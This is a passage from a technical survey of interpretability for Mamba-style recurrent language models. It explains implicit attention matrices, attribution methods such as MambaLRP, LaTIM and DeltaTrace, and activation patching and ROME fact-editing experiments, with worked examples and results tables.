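| Input $x_j$ | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Write gate $B_j$ | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Decay $A_j$ | – | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weight on the output at token 3 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Contribution (weight × input) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The layer writes token 1 at full strength, then keeps half of it at token 2 and nine tenths of the remainder at token 3, so token 1's final weight is $1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. The contributions sum to the output, 2.8. Token 3 has the smallest weight but contributes the most because its input is large, which a picture of the weights alone would not show.

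Unlike softmax attention weights, these weights can be negative and needn't add up to one (here they add up to 1.55). The tokens between an older token and the output also have more influence on the older token's weight. In a softmax layer, they affect that weight only by taking up a share of the total, but in Mamba each of them multiplies it by its own decay factor.

### One matrix for every channel

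A Mamba layer runs a separate recurrence in each of its channels, so each channel has its own weight matrix. Ali and colleagues compared a small Mamba image model, which has 384 channels per layer, with a transformer of similar size that has three attention heads. Within a channel, each of the $N$ state numbers has its own matrix, and the layer adds these matrices together. Ali and colleagues estimate that if these are counted separately, a Mamba layer produces roughly $100N$ times as many matrices as a transformer layer.

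*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) gives the example of a language model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers of 1,024 channels, which produces 49,152 matrices for every text. On a text of 1,000 tokens, each matrix has about half a million weights that can be nonzero, so all the matrices together have about 25 billion. Mamba-2 has far fewer matrices because the channels in a head share one decay factor.

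There are too many of these matrices to inspect one by one, so every method has to combine them, which can hide a token's effect. If token 5 has a weight of 0.9 in one channel and −0.9 in another, the average is zero even though the token affects both channels. The matrices in a layer do resemble each other somewhat. Ali and colleagues point out that the channels share the quantities that determine what the layer reads and writes, and differ only in their step sizes and in the learned matrix $A$.

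### From layers to a whole model

To trace an answer through a model's dozens of layers, Ali and colleagues adapted three ways of combining attention maps that researchers had already used on transformers. Raw attention averages the matrices over channels and layers. Attention rollout averages over channels within each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers, so it includes influence that passes through intermediate tokens. Mamba-Attribution first multiplies each layer's average matrix by the gradient of the answer under study and keeps only the positive part. Its map is specific to that answer, while raw attention and rollout give the same map whichever answer an analyst asks about.

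They tested the maps mainly on image classifiers, which read a picture as a sequence of patches. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with those the map rated most relevant, and measured the average accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy falls quickly. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant pixels, in which case accuracy should stay high.

These maps cover only the recurrence. A Mamba layer also runs a short convolution before the recurrence, applies a nonlinear function called SiLU, and multiplies the result by a gate. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, put these steps into the matrix as well:

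$$H = W\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

$M$ represents the convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours; $Z$ is the multiplier that SiLU applies at each position; $\alpha$ is the matrix from the recurrence; and $W$ is the gate. Mamba-2 has one more factor for its normalisation.

The convolution can change which token appears most important. Suppose it replaces each input in the example with the average of that input and the previous one. Token 1 then enters the recurrence at positions 1 and 2, and its weight rises to $0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.675$. Token 2's weight falls to 0.55 and token 3's to 0.1, so token 1 now has the largest weight. The gate multiplies a whole row of one channel by the same number, so it can't reorder the tokens within that channel, but it determines which channels matter most.

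The table gives average accuracy in the blackout test. Both Mamba columns are for the same kind of model, and the transformer columns give results for the same three techniques on a standard image transformer.

| Map | Most relevant first (lower is better): recurrence only | All components | Transformer | Least relevant first (higher is better): recurrence only | All components | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
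| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

The full matrix does better than the recurrence alone in every row. The comparison with the transformer is weaker evidence, since Ali and colleagues warn that such figures don't show that one model is easier to explain than another. Their Mamba model may simply react more strongly to blacked-out patches.

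Zimerman and colleagues also removed components one at a time and checked how well the maps outlined the object in the picture. Pixel accuracy was 79.6% with everything included, 75.1% without the gate and 70.0% without the convolution, lower than with the recurrence alone (72.4%). Removing SiLU made almost no difference. Maps score well on this test if they cover the whole object, even if the model used only part of it.

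The evidence on language is less clear. On school science questions, the full matrix raised one score from 0.915 to 0.934 and lowered another from 1.765 to 1.588. Zimerman and colleagues describe both changes as improvements, but according to their caption, lower is better for the first score and higher is better for the second.

The same approach works for other recurrent designs. At every token, Griffin multiplies its state by a gate computed from the input, so the weight of an old token is again a product of later decay factors. In the version of RWKV that Zimerman and colleagues analysed, the weights before the final gate are positive and add up to one. Each channel forgets at a fixed learned rate, so the tokens between an old token and the output can't change how fast it is forgotten, as they can in Mamba.

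### Making the scores add up

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) passes a score backwards through the model instead of building matrices. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output score among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, until it reaches the words. Each input's share is called its relevance. The central rule, conservation, requires the total relevance entering a layer to equal the total leaving it.

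The method starts by multiplying each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. For a purely linear function, these products add up exactly to the output. This property fails at three places in Mamba, and the method corrects each one by treating part of the computation as a constant during the backward pass.

SiLU multiplies a number $x$ by the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$, a value between 0 and 1 that itself depends on $x$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but the relevance, computed as gradient times input, is 2.18 because the gradient also includes the effect of $x$ on the sigmoid. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant makes the relevance equal the output, 1.76.

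The recurrence has the same problem, because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold them constant at the values they had when the model ran. Within one recurrence, this gives each token its implicit attention weight multiplied by its input, or 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 in the example. Unlike rollout, LRP keeps the channels and signs separate as it works back through the layers, so opposite contributions don't cancel in an average at each layer.

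The final gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If one branch computes $2x$ and the other $3x$, the output at $x = 1$ is 6, but the gradient times the input is 12. The fix treats half of the product as a constant, which halves the relevance to 6. Holding one branch constant would also make the relevance equal the output, but it produced less faithful explanations in tests.

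An analyst marks the chosen quantities as constants in the code, then runs the model forwards once and backwards once. Small errors remain because layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns no relevance to the bias terms that some layers add.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method by deleting features in both orders and measuring the output score of the predicted class. The table gives the gap between the two orders, so higher is better. The text columns show results for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters.

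| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Hidden attention, attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| Earlier LRP rules | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

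Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. MambaLRP did best, and the unrepaired gradient method was worse than random. Removing the repair to the recurrence lowered the score for the model in this comparison from 1.978 to 0.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 0.144 on images. Removing either of the other repairs lowered the scores much less.

The researchers also used the method to check whether a model gave the right answer for the right reason. They hid a passkey among repeated sentences, asked a Mamba model for it, and checked whether the most relevant tokens were at the passkey's position. In a separate test on 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens, relevance fell mostly on the last few tokens, but some relevant tokens came much earlier. For example, when the model completed an album's release date with 1972, the method highlighted earlier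 dates in the text.

### A separate vector for each token

Pitorro and Treviso split each layer's output into one vector per earlier token. The vector $T_i(x_j)$ is the part of the output at token $i$ that came from token $j$, and these vectors add up to the whole output. An analyst can score each vector by its length, by an estimate of how much closer it brings the output to its final value, or by how far it pushes the model towards a particular next word.

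The main obstacle is again SiLU. The convolution mixes several tokens before SiLU is applied, and the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens each contribute 1, the layer computes SiLU(2) = 1.76, but applying SiLU to each token separately gives 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46. LaTIM applies SiLU to each part separately despite this error. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Retraining the model without SiLU removed the error and left translation quality almost unchanged, at 83.3 compared with 83.4. But someone who has to audit a model as it is can't retrain it. Zimerman and colleagues instead keep the sum exact by treating the SiLU multiplier as a constant.

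In the copying test, small models repeated a string of 50 tokens. Pitorro and Treviso examined the layer that did the copying and checked whether each method linked a copied token to its original. Average precision ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | Average precision, Mamba-1 | Average precision, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Hidden attention, attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 |
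| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, distance to final output | 0.47 | 0.71 |

MambaLRP came last in the copying test, although it had beaten the hidden-attention maps in the deletion tests. Deletion tests show whether the output depends on the highlighted words, while the copying test shows whether the map matches a pattern that the researchers expect. The copying test also favors maps of a single layer over methods that follow relevance through the whole model.

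The results were closer on translation. On German–English sentences with known word alignments, using the larger Mamba-1 model, LaTIM had an error rate of 0.44, MambaLRP 0.47 and hidden attention 0.85. But LaTIM's figure comes from its best-scoring layer, and its error rate rose to 0.69 when it combined all layers into one map. Picking the best layer requires already knowing the correct alignment, so the evidence favours MambaLRP for tracing an unfamiliar answer.

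Pitorro and Treviso also used LaTIM to study failures. When a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters had to return the number stored under one of several keys, it gave the wrong number, and the map showed inconsistent weight on the right key. In a task that required finding the three most common words in a passage, the weight on repeated words declined over time. This is compatible with Airlangga and colleagues' finding that Mamba writes repeated material more weakly.

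### Influence on everything that follows

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, measure something else. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, calls a system controllable if its inputs can move its state wherever one likes. Their influence score for token $k$ adds up the size of its effect on every output from $k$ to the end of the text:

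$$I_k = \sum_{j \ge k} \Big\lVert C_j \Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{j} A_i\Big) B_k \Big\rVert$$

The formula sums one column of the implicit attention matrix, ignoring signs. (The printed product stops at $j-1$, one decay factor short of what the unrolled recurrence requires.) If all read gates in the example equal 1, token 1 scores $1 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.95$ and token 2 scores $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. These scores are nearly equal, although token 2 has twice as much weight as token 1 on the last output. Because the score adds up a token's weights on all outputs, it can't explain a particular answer. An analyst can calculate it for all tokens in one pass from the end of the text to the beginning.

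Mabrok and Zafari computed the score for three Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It was higher in the larger models, and 6 to 11 times as high in the late layers as in the early ones. In their six experiments, they did not test whether deleting high-scoring tokens changes the output, or compare the score with another attribution method. Their abstract and results also conflict. In the abstract they describe a strong bias towards recent tokens, but in the results they report higher scores for early ones. They also write in the abstract that only one model ranked content words above function words, but in the results that all three did. Their pseudocode omits the step size from the write term, although the step size is part of the gate that Yarden and colleagues found to be decisive for recall. For now, the score is better suited to comparing layers or models than to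 showing that a word affected the output.

### Giving the gates their share

Holding the gates constant makes the scores add up, but it leaves out a token's effect on how much of the earlier state is kept. Replacing token 3 in the example with a neutral token, whose input is 0 and whose decay factor is 0.1, lowers the output from 2.8 to 0.2. That is a drop of 2.6, but token 3's contribution was only 1.0. The other 1.6 comes from the change in decay factor. Token 3 kept nine tenths of the state that tokens 1 and 2 had written, and the fixed-gate calculation attributes all of that retained state to tokens 1 and 2.

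The phonebook experiment by Yarden and colleagues is a realistic case. A method that holds the gates constant would credit the digits of the phone number, but it would give the word "target" no credit in the layers where that word only raised the gates.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, include the gates. Their method compares two runs of the model on the same fixed response. In one run the prompt is intact, and in the other a neutral end-of-sequence token replaces every word under study. The difference in the response's log-probability, $\Delta F$, is the amount to explain, and the method divides it into signed scores $A_i$:

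$$\sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

Words with positive scores supported the response, and words with negative scores counted against it. An analyst can add up the scores of all the words in a sentence or passage.

Gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, but deleting a word is a large change. DeltaTrace therefore replaces each gradient with a secant slope, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input between the runs with and without the word. When two changing quantities are multiplied, DeltaTrace splits the credit for their joint effect equally between them.

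Suppose the reference run replaces all three tokens in the example with the neutral one, and the only decay factor this changes is the one at token 3. The reference output is 0, so the amount to explain is 2.8. Just before token 3, the state is 2 in the original run and 0 in the reference run. The decay factor at token 3 is 0.9 in the original run and 0.1 in the reference run. Multiplying the change in the state by the average decay factor gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$, which tokens 1 and 2 share equally. Multiplying the change in the decay factor by the average state gives $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. Token 3 gets this 0.8 plus the 1.0 from its own write.

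| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates held constant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Credit shared with the gates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Both rows add up to 2.8, so we can't tell from conservation alone which division is right. The equal split is a convention, and a different reference token would also change the scores.

Liang and colleagues apply this to the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5, using two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass starts from each readout and moves back through the memory one update at a time, passing credit to the value, the key, the two gates and the previous state. Each layer does this calculation twice, with the two runs in opposite order, and averages the results. The backward pass also goes through the softmax-attention layers, so one set of scores covers a whole hybrid model. The extra storage grows in proportion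 to the length of the text.

The evaluation compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, an earlier method for explaining long responses, on 1,243 examples using the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. Recovery is the percentage of the relevant evidence found among the highest-ranked 10% of tokens. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it is the percentage of examples in which the top 30% contained every supporting fact. A lower deletion score is better because it means that masking the top-ranked tokens quickly makes the response less likely.

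| Task | Recovery, FlashTrace | Recovery, DeltaTrace | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values of 2 keys | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Find 2 values of one key | 60.5% | 83.5% | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Follow a variable through 2 steps | 67.8% | 94.2% | 0.151 | 0.110 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
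| Mathematics problems | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

DeltaTrace recovered more evidence than the other method on all eleven tasks that measured it, and had a lower deletion score on nine of thirteen. The deletion test may favour DeltaTrace, because masking uses the same end-of-sequence token as DeltaTrace's reference run. The recovery test avoids this problem, but it is valid only if the model used the evidence the researchers had marked. Both methods did badly with eight keys.

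DeltaTrace was also compared with five other methods on Qwen3-8B, a transformer without recurrent layers, and had the lowest deletion score on ten of thirteen tasks. On HotpotQA, it was slightly behind a version of LRP for transformers, at 85.4% against 87.5%, a difference of one question out of 48. Liang and colleagues didn't run MambaLRP or LaTIM, which other researchers had built for Mamba. No experiment so far shows whether crediting the gates in this way works better than holding them constant on the same recurrent model.

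### Why a saved state is not enough

All of these methods need the input history, because the final state holds only the sum of the tokens' contributions. With the example's gates, the inputs 0, 2 and 5 leave the same state as 2, 1 and 5, but in the first sequence token 1 contributes nothing and token 2 contributes 1.8.

A log of the gates and inputs would solve this, but it soon becomes larger than the state. In the 370-million-parameter model that Pitorro and Treviso describe, with 16 state numbers per channel, the state would hold about 786,000 numbers. Recording each channel's input and step size, along with the read and write vectors that the channels share, takes about 100,000 numbers per token, so the log outgrows the state after eight tokens. Keeping the text for a replay is much cheaper. (A later section discusses when a replay is possible.)

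An inspector who has a snapshot from partway through the text, plus everything after it, can get a partial answer. Unrolling the recurrence from the snapshot $h_s$ gives

$$y_i = C_i\Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{i} A_k\Big)h_s + \sum_{j=s+1}^{i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j$$

With a snapshot taken after token 2, the inspector can work out that 1.8 of the final output came from earlier material and 1.0 from token 3, but can't divide the 1.8 between tokens 1 and 2. This split is exact for a single layer. In a deep model, the inputs to the upper layers at later tokens also carry information from before the snapshot, so the earlier text contributes more than the snapshot's share.

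The scores also cover only the words in the context. If a model names a country's capital from what it learned in training, these methods still divide the answer's score among the words of the question, even though the fact came from the slow weights.

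## Where does Mamba keep facts learned in training, and can they be edited?

The prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" does not contain the word "basketball", so a model that completes it correctly takes the answer from its slow weights. The model can only recognise the person once it has read "Jordan", but it has to answer two words later. Mamba has no attention layers, so only its recurrent state and short convolution can carry the result across those two words. Finding "basketball" in a state therefore doesn't show that the user typed it.

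Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied how a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls such facts, and ran the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In transformers, earlier researchers had traced much of this recall to the feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, but each of its layers has three large learned matrices. $W_a$ prepares the input to the convolution and the recurrence, $W_g$ computes the gate, and $W_o$ turns their product into the layer's output:

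$$o_i = W_o\,(s_i \odot g_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is what the recurrence returns at token $i$, $g_i$ is the gate, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which internal vectors an answer depends on by copying them from one run of the model into another. Sharma and colleagues first run the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and save all its internal vectors. They then run it on the same prompt with "Pelé" as the subject, which changes the answer from "basketball" to "soccer". Finally, they repeat the Pelé run but replace a single vector, such as the residual stream at one token and layer, with the one saved from the Jordan run, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If "basketball" becomes likely again, the copied vector carried information that leads to that answer.

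They measure this as the indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{patched}}(o) - p^*(o)}{p(o) - p^*(o)}$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability of the right answer in the Jordan run, $p^*(o)$ its probability in the Pelé run, and $p^*_{\text{patched}}(o)$ its probability after the replacement. If these are 0.80, 0.02 and 0.41, the effect is 0.5, so the vector restored half of what the change of name had removed.

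On average across 400 facts of six kinds, such as companies' headquarters and athletes' sports, two places restored the answer. One was the last token of the prompt in the later layers, as expected, since a vector there already reflects most of the finished computation. The other was the last token of the subject, "Jordan", in the early and middle layers. The same two places restored the answer in Pythia.

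The switch between the subject's last token and the end of the prompt was sharper in Mamba. Up to about layer 46 of 64, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the subject's last token and almost none at the end of the prompt. After layer 46, the effect at the end of the prompt jumped to 1.0.

Sharma and colleagues then patched the parts of each layer separately, in windows of ten layers. The recurrence's output $s_i$ mattered only at the end of the prompt, as attention does in transformers. The gate mattered more at the subject, but its effect was very weak. The layer's full output mattered in both places. In Pythia, the feed-forward layers mattered at the subject but not at the end, and no part of a Mamba layer specialises in this way.

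To find which matrix recalls the fact, Sharma and colleagues restored the residual stream at "Jordan" while holding one part of the later computation at its Pelé values. Below about layer 27, blocking $o_i$ reduced the effect of the restoration most, followed by $g_i$ and then $s_i$. The ranking of $o_i$ is weak evidence by itself, because blocking the layer's output also blocks the two vectors that feed it. They tried to isolate $W_o$ by subtracting the effects of $s_i$ and $g_i$ from that of $o_i$, and found a substantial remainder at the subject. But the layer multiplies $s_i$ by $g_i$. If both are 1 in the Jordan run and 0 in the Pelé run, restoring either one alone gives a product of 0, and restoring both gives 1. The subtraction would then assign the whole effect to $W_o$, even though that matrix is identical in every run.

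### From the subject to the answer

Recall at the subject's last token leaves the model with a vector for "Jordan" that may encode many facts about him. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a simple formula can pick out the one that the prompt asks for. They replaced the rest of the model's computation, $F$, with a linear map plus a constant:

$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx \beta J \mathbf{s} + b$$

The vector $\mathbf{s}$ represents the subject, and $r$ is the relation, such as "professionally played". $J$ is a matrix of derivatives averaged over five example facts with the same relation and then reduced in rank, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The formula gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations for Mamba and 11 for Pythia. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers, so a linear reading of the subject's vector will find some kinds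 of fact and miss others.

The researchers also looked for the layers that move the information. At a chosen token, they replaced the input to the convolution and recurrence with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops the token from passing specific information to later positions by that route but leaves its own residual stream in place. They did this in windows of ten layers for 700 facts and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell.

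Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer most in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where patching had found the switch from the subject to the end of the prompt. Blocking the other words of the prompt, which specify the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early and middle layers. Blocking only the subject's last token had the largest effect around layers 20 and 21, which suggests that the model needs the complete name by then.

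This method cuts a token off from all later tokens at once. In a transformer, the link between two chosen tokens can be cut by removing one attention weight, but Sharma and colleagues found this hard to do in Mamba. Mamba's convolution spreads each token over the next three positions, so deleting the token's own term in the unrolled recurrence leaves traces in its neighbours' terms. In a first attempt, the model could often still use information from the deleted token.

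In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) deleted single links between tokens by setting entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero in nine consecutive layers. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly. Cutting the links from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon Mamba 7B and GPT-2, and further tests on Llama 3 and Mistral models showed the same pattern. The method removes something the models need, but it may understate how much, because the convolution leaves traces of each token in the tokens just after it.

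Endy and colleagues found that Mamba models depend on the words that specify the relation only in later layers, whereas Sharma and colleagues saw large effects for those words in earlier ones. These results appear to conflict, but the interventions differ. Endy and colleagues cut only the links to the last token, so the relation words could still pass information to each other in early layers.

Endy and colleagues also sorted each layer's channels by how slowly they forget. Cutting the subject's links only in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect. The slow channels therefore seem to carry facts from the subject to the answer, much as slow channels preserved the first statement in Airlangga and colleagues' lists. For reasons that remain unexplained, stopping the last token from contributing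 to its own output in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1. Such interventions can evidently push a model into unusual behaviour, so a change in the answer doesn't always mean that the link carried the fact.

### A circuit that carries names

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, traced information through a single layer. Their prompts name three people, then mention two of them again. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the model has to complete "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with "Lucas". Because the answer is in the prompt, the task requires no particular fact from training and isolates how the model carries and selects information. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters gets about 96% of such prompts right.

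Patching and deleting whole layers both pointed to layers 0 and 39 of the model's 48. To see which layers move information between tokens, the researchers replaced the inputs to every layer's convolution and recurrence with vectors from a prompt with different names. They then restored the original inputs one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, and layer 15 was also in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it seems mostly to process each token separately.

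In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name forward by one position, so the name enters the recurrent state at the following token. Koren and colleagues found that the convolution in their small recall network does something similar, which lets the layer handle a key and its value together. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the larger model shifts names. The layer outputs its result almost entirely at the last token. Removing its connections from all other positions lowered the accuracy of a stripped-down version of the model from 85.2% to 83.8%.

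The researchers could also change which name the layer stored. For each name, they averaged the recurrence's input over 50 to 100 prompts. Subtracting the current name's average and adding another name's made the model favour the substituted name more than 95% of the time. Averages taken at any one of the first three positions also worked at the other two, but they transferred much less well to the repeated names in the second sentence. The recurrence's input therefore encodes whether a name is new or repeated, which an earlier layer must have supplied.

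### Rank-one edits

To change a learned fact, an editor has to alter the slow weights. Sharma and colleagues used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that Meng and colleagues had developed for transformers. It treats a weight matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make the model say that Emmanuel Macron is the President of England, ROME takes the matrix's input at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron" as the key $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "England" while disturbing other answers as little as possible. The edit installs this pair:

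$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $k k^\top$ over the keys from a large sample of ordinary text. The fraction's last factor times $k_*$ equals its denominator, so $W' k_* = W k_* + (v_* - W k_*) = v_*$.

Sharma and colleagues tried this on $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ in each layer, using 2,000 invented facts from the CounterFact dataset. They combined three measures into one score. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure for reworded prompts, and specificity measures whether similar subjects keep their own answers.

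| Matrix | What it feeds | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | Convolution and recurrence | High scores in a range of layers, but poor generalisation in the early ones |
| $W_g$ | Gate | Good generalisation in early layers, sudden failures at some middle layers, and a decline after about layer 43 |
| $W_o$ | Residual stream | Best overall score and generalisation, with a decline after about layer 43 |

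Edits to any of the three matrices succeed over a range of early and middle layers, as edits to the feed-forward matrices do in Pythia. The paper plots the scores by layer but doesn't tabulate them, so the comparison with Pythia is based on the shape of the curves. Efficacy is also a lenient measure, since an edit that raises the probability of "England" to 2% counts as a success if the probability of "France" has fallen to 1%. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a later benchmark, QAEdit, on which edits succeeded less often when models answered natural questions or wrote free-form answers.

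### An edit is a delta-rule write

Let $C$ be the identity matrix and let $k_*$ have length one. The denominator becomes 1 and the edit reduces to

$$W' = W + (v_* - W k_*)\,k_*^\top$$

The delta rule with write strength 1 is $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t (v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$. Transposing both sides and writing $W$ for $S^\top$ gives $W_t = W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top$, which has the same form as ROME's edit. Editing a fact in slow weights and writing to a delta-rule memory are therefore the same operation on a matrix. ROME searches for its value $v_*$ by optimisation, while a recurrent layer computes its value in one pass. ROME's edit also remains in the weights after the session ends.

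Both operations also cause crosstalk. An edit changes what the matrix returns for any other key $k_i$ by

$$(v_* - W k_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_i}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

With $C$ equal to the identity and keys of length one, the fraction is the overlap $k_*^\top k_i$, as in the delta rule. For the earlier keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, an edit under the second key then shifts what the first returns by 0.6 of the correction. If $C$ is instead the average over these two keys, the edit acts along $(0, 1.25)$, which has a dot product of 1 with the second key and 0 with the first, so the second key receives the full correction and what the first returns doesn't change.

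This complete protection is possible because there are only two keys in two dimensions. With more keys than dimensions, the formula can only minimise the average squared disturbance over the sample. A delta-rule layer has no statistics about a sample of keys and writes along the key itself.

$C$ cannot help when two prompts produce the same key. The model reads from left to right, so "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" and "Emmanuel Macron was born in" produce the same key at "Macron". If both facts are edited in the same matrix, the second edit replaces the output set by the first, and the first fact survives only if the new value happens to preserve it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) examines sequences of edits about one subject, using six editing methods on three language models.

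Long sequences of edits can do wider damage. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that applying many edits in turn with the original ROME could make a model collapse, and that a revised version, r-ROME, fixed the problem. Crosstalk alone therefore did not make the collapse inevitable.

### Does the place that patching finds matter?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that patching was a poor guide to where to edit facts in GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters. For 652 facts, the study measured how strongly patching pointed to each layer and how well an edit there worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, the patching result and edit success had a slightly negative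 correlation.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for patching to explain. But that ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and patching never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

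They suggest that a fact builds up over many layers and that an edit elsewhere can override it. They accept that patching correctly identifies the subject's last token as important, and editing at that token does work better on average than editing at others. But they object to using patching to choose which layer to edit.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located in the edited place. They used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter transformer as the likely location of truthfulness. With a simple edit, these heads worked far better than random ones. With optimised edits, random heads often did just as well, and for 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads, editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

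In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to where to edit, but argue that a better way of locating facts does help. They looked for the layers that add facts to the subject's vector, for example by finding where a probe for an athlete's sport suddenly becomes accurate. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of those layers in three transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This made the old answers harder to recover through multiple-choice questions. When the researchers retrained the models on half of the edited facts, the old answers returned more slowly or not at all.

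The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Edits in many places can change the answer to a given prompt, but the choice of place seems to matter more if the old fact has to be gone. Sharma and colleagues' results for Mamba address whether an edit can change the answer. They tried edits at every layer, partly because of Hase and colleagues' finding. Patching predicted the rough limit of the editable range but not the best matrix to edit, which wasn't the gate, even though the gate had looked most like a transformer's feed-forward layer. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether the original answers could be recovered from an edited Mamba, so their results don't show that the edits deleted the old facts.

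### Larger and hybrid models

Sharma and colleagues speculated that reading text from left to right forces a model to recall facts at the subject's last token, because only then has it read the whole name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) complicates this explanation. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words over several passes and don't have to work from left to right, yet early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token mediate recall there too.

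Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, localised knowledge more coarsely in a hybrid model, Qwen3.5-9B. They cut the model off after a given layer and sent the result straight to its output step. Scores on six tests of general knowledge and common sense rose gradually as they kept more layers, but the ability to look up a value in the prompt appeared suddenly at layer 19, a softmax-attention layer. With 24 of the 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its lookup performance but only 47% of its performance on the knowledge tests, after correcting for guessing. Learned knowledge thus seems to draw on most of the network's depth, though some of it may be present earlier in a form that the output step can't read. The experiment doesn't separate the role of the recurrent layers' weights from that of the feed-forward layers' weights.

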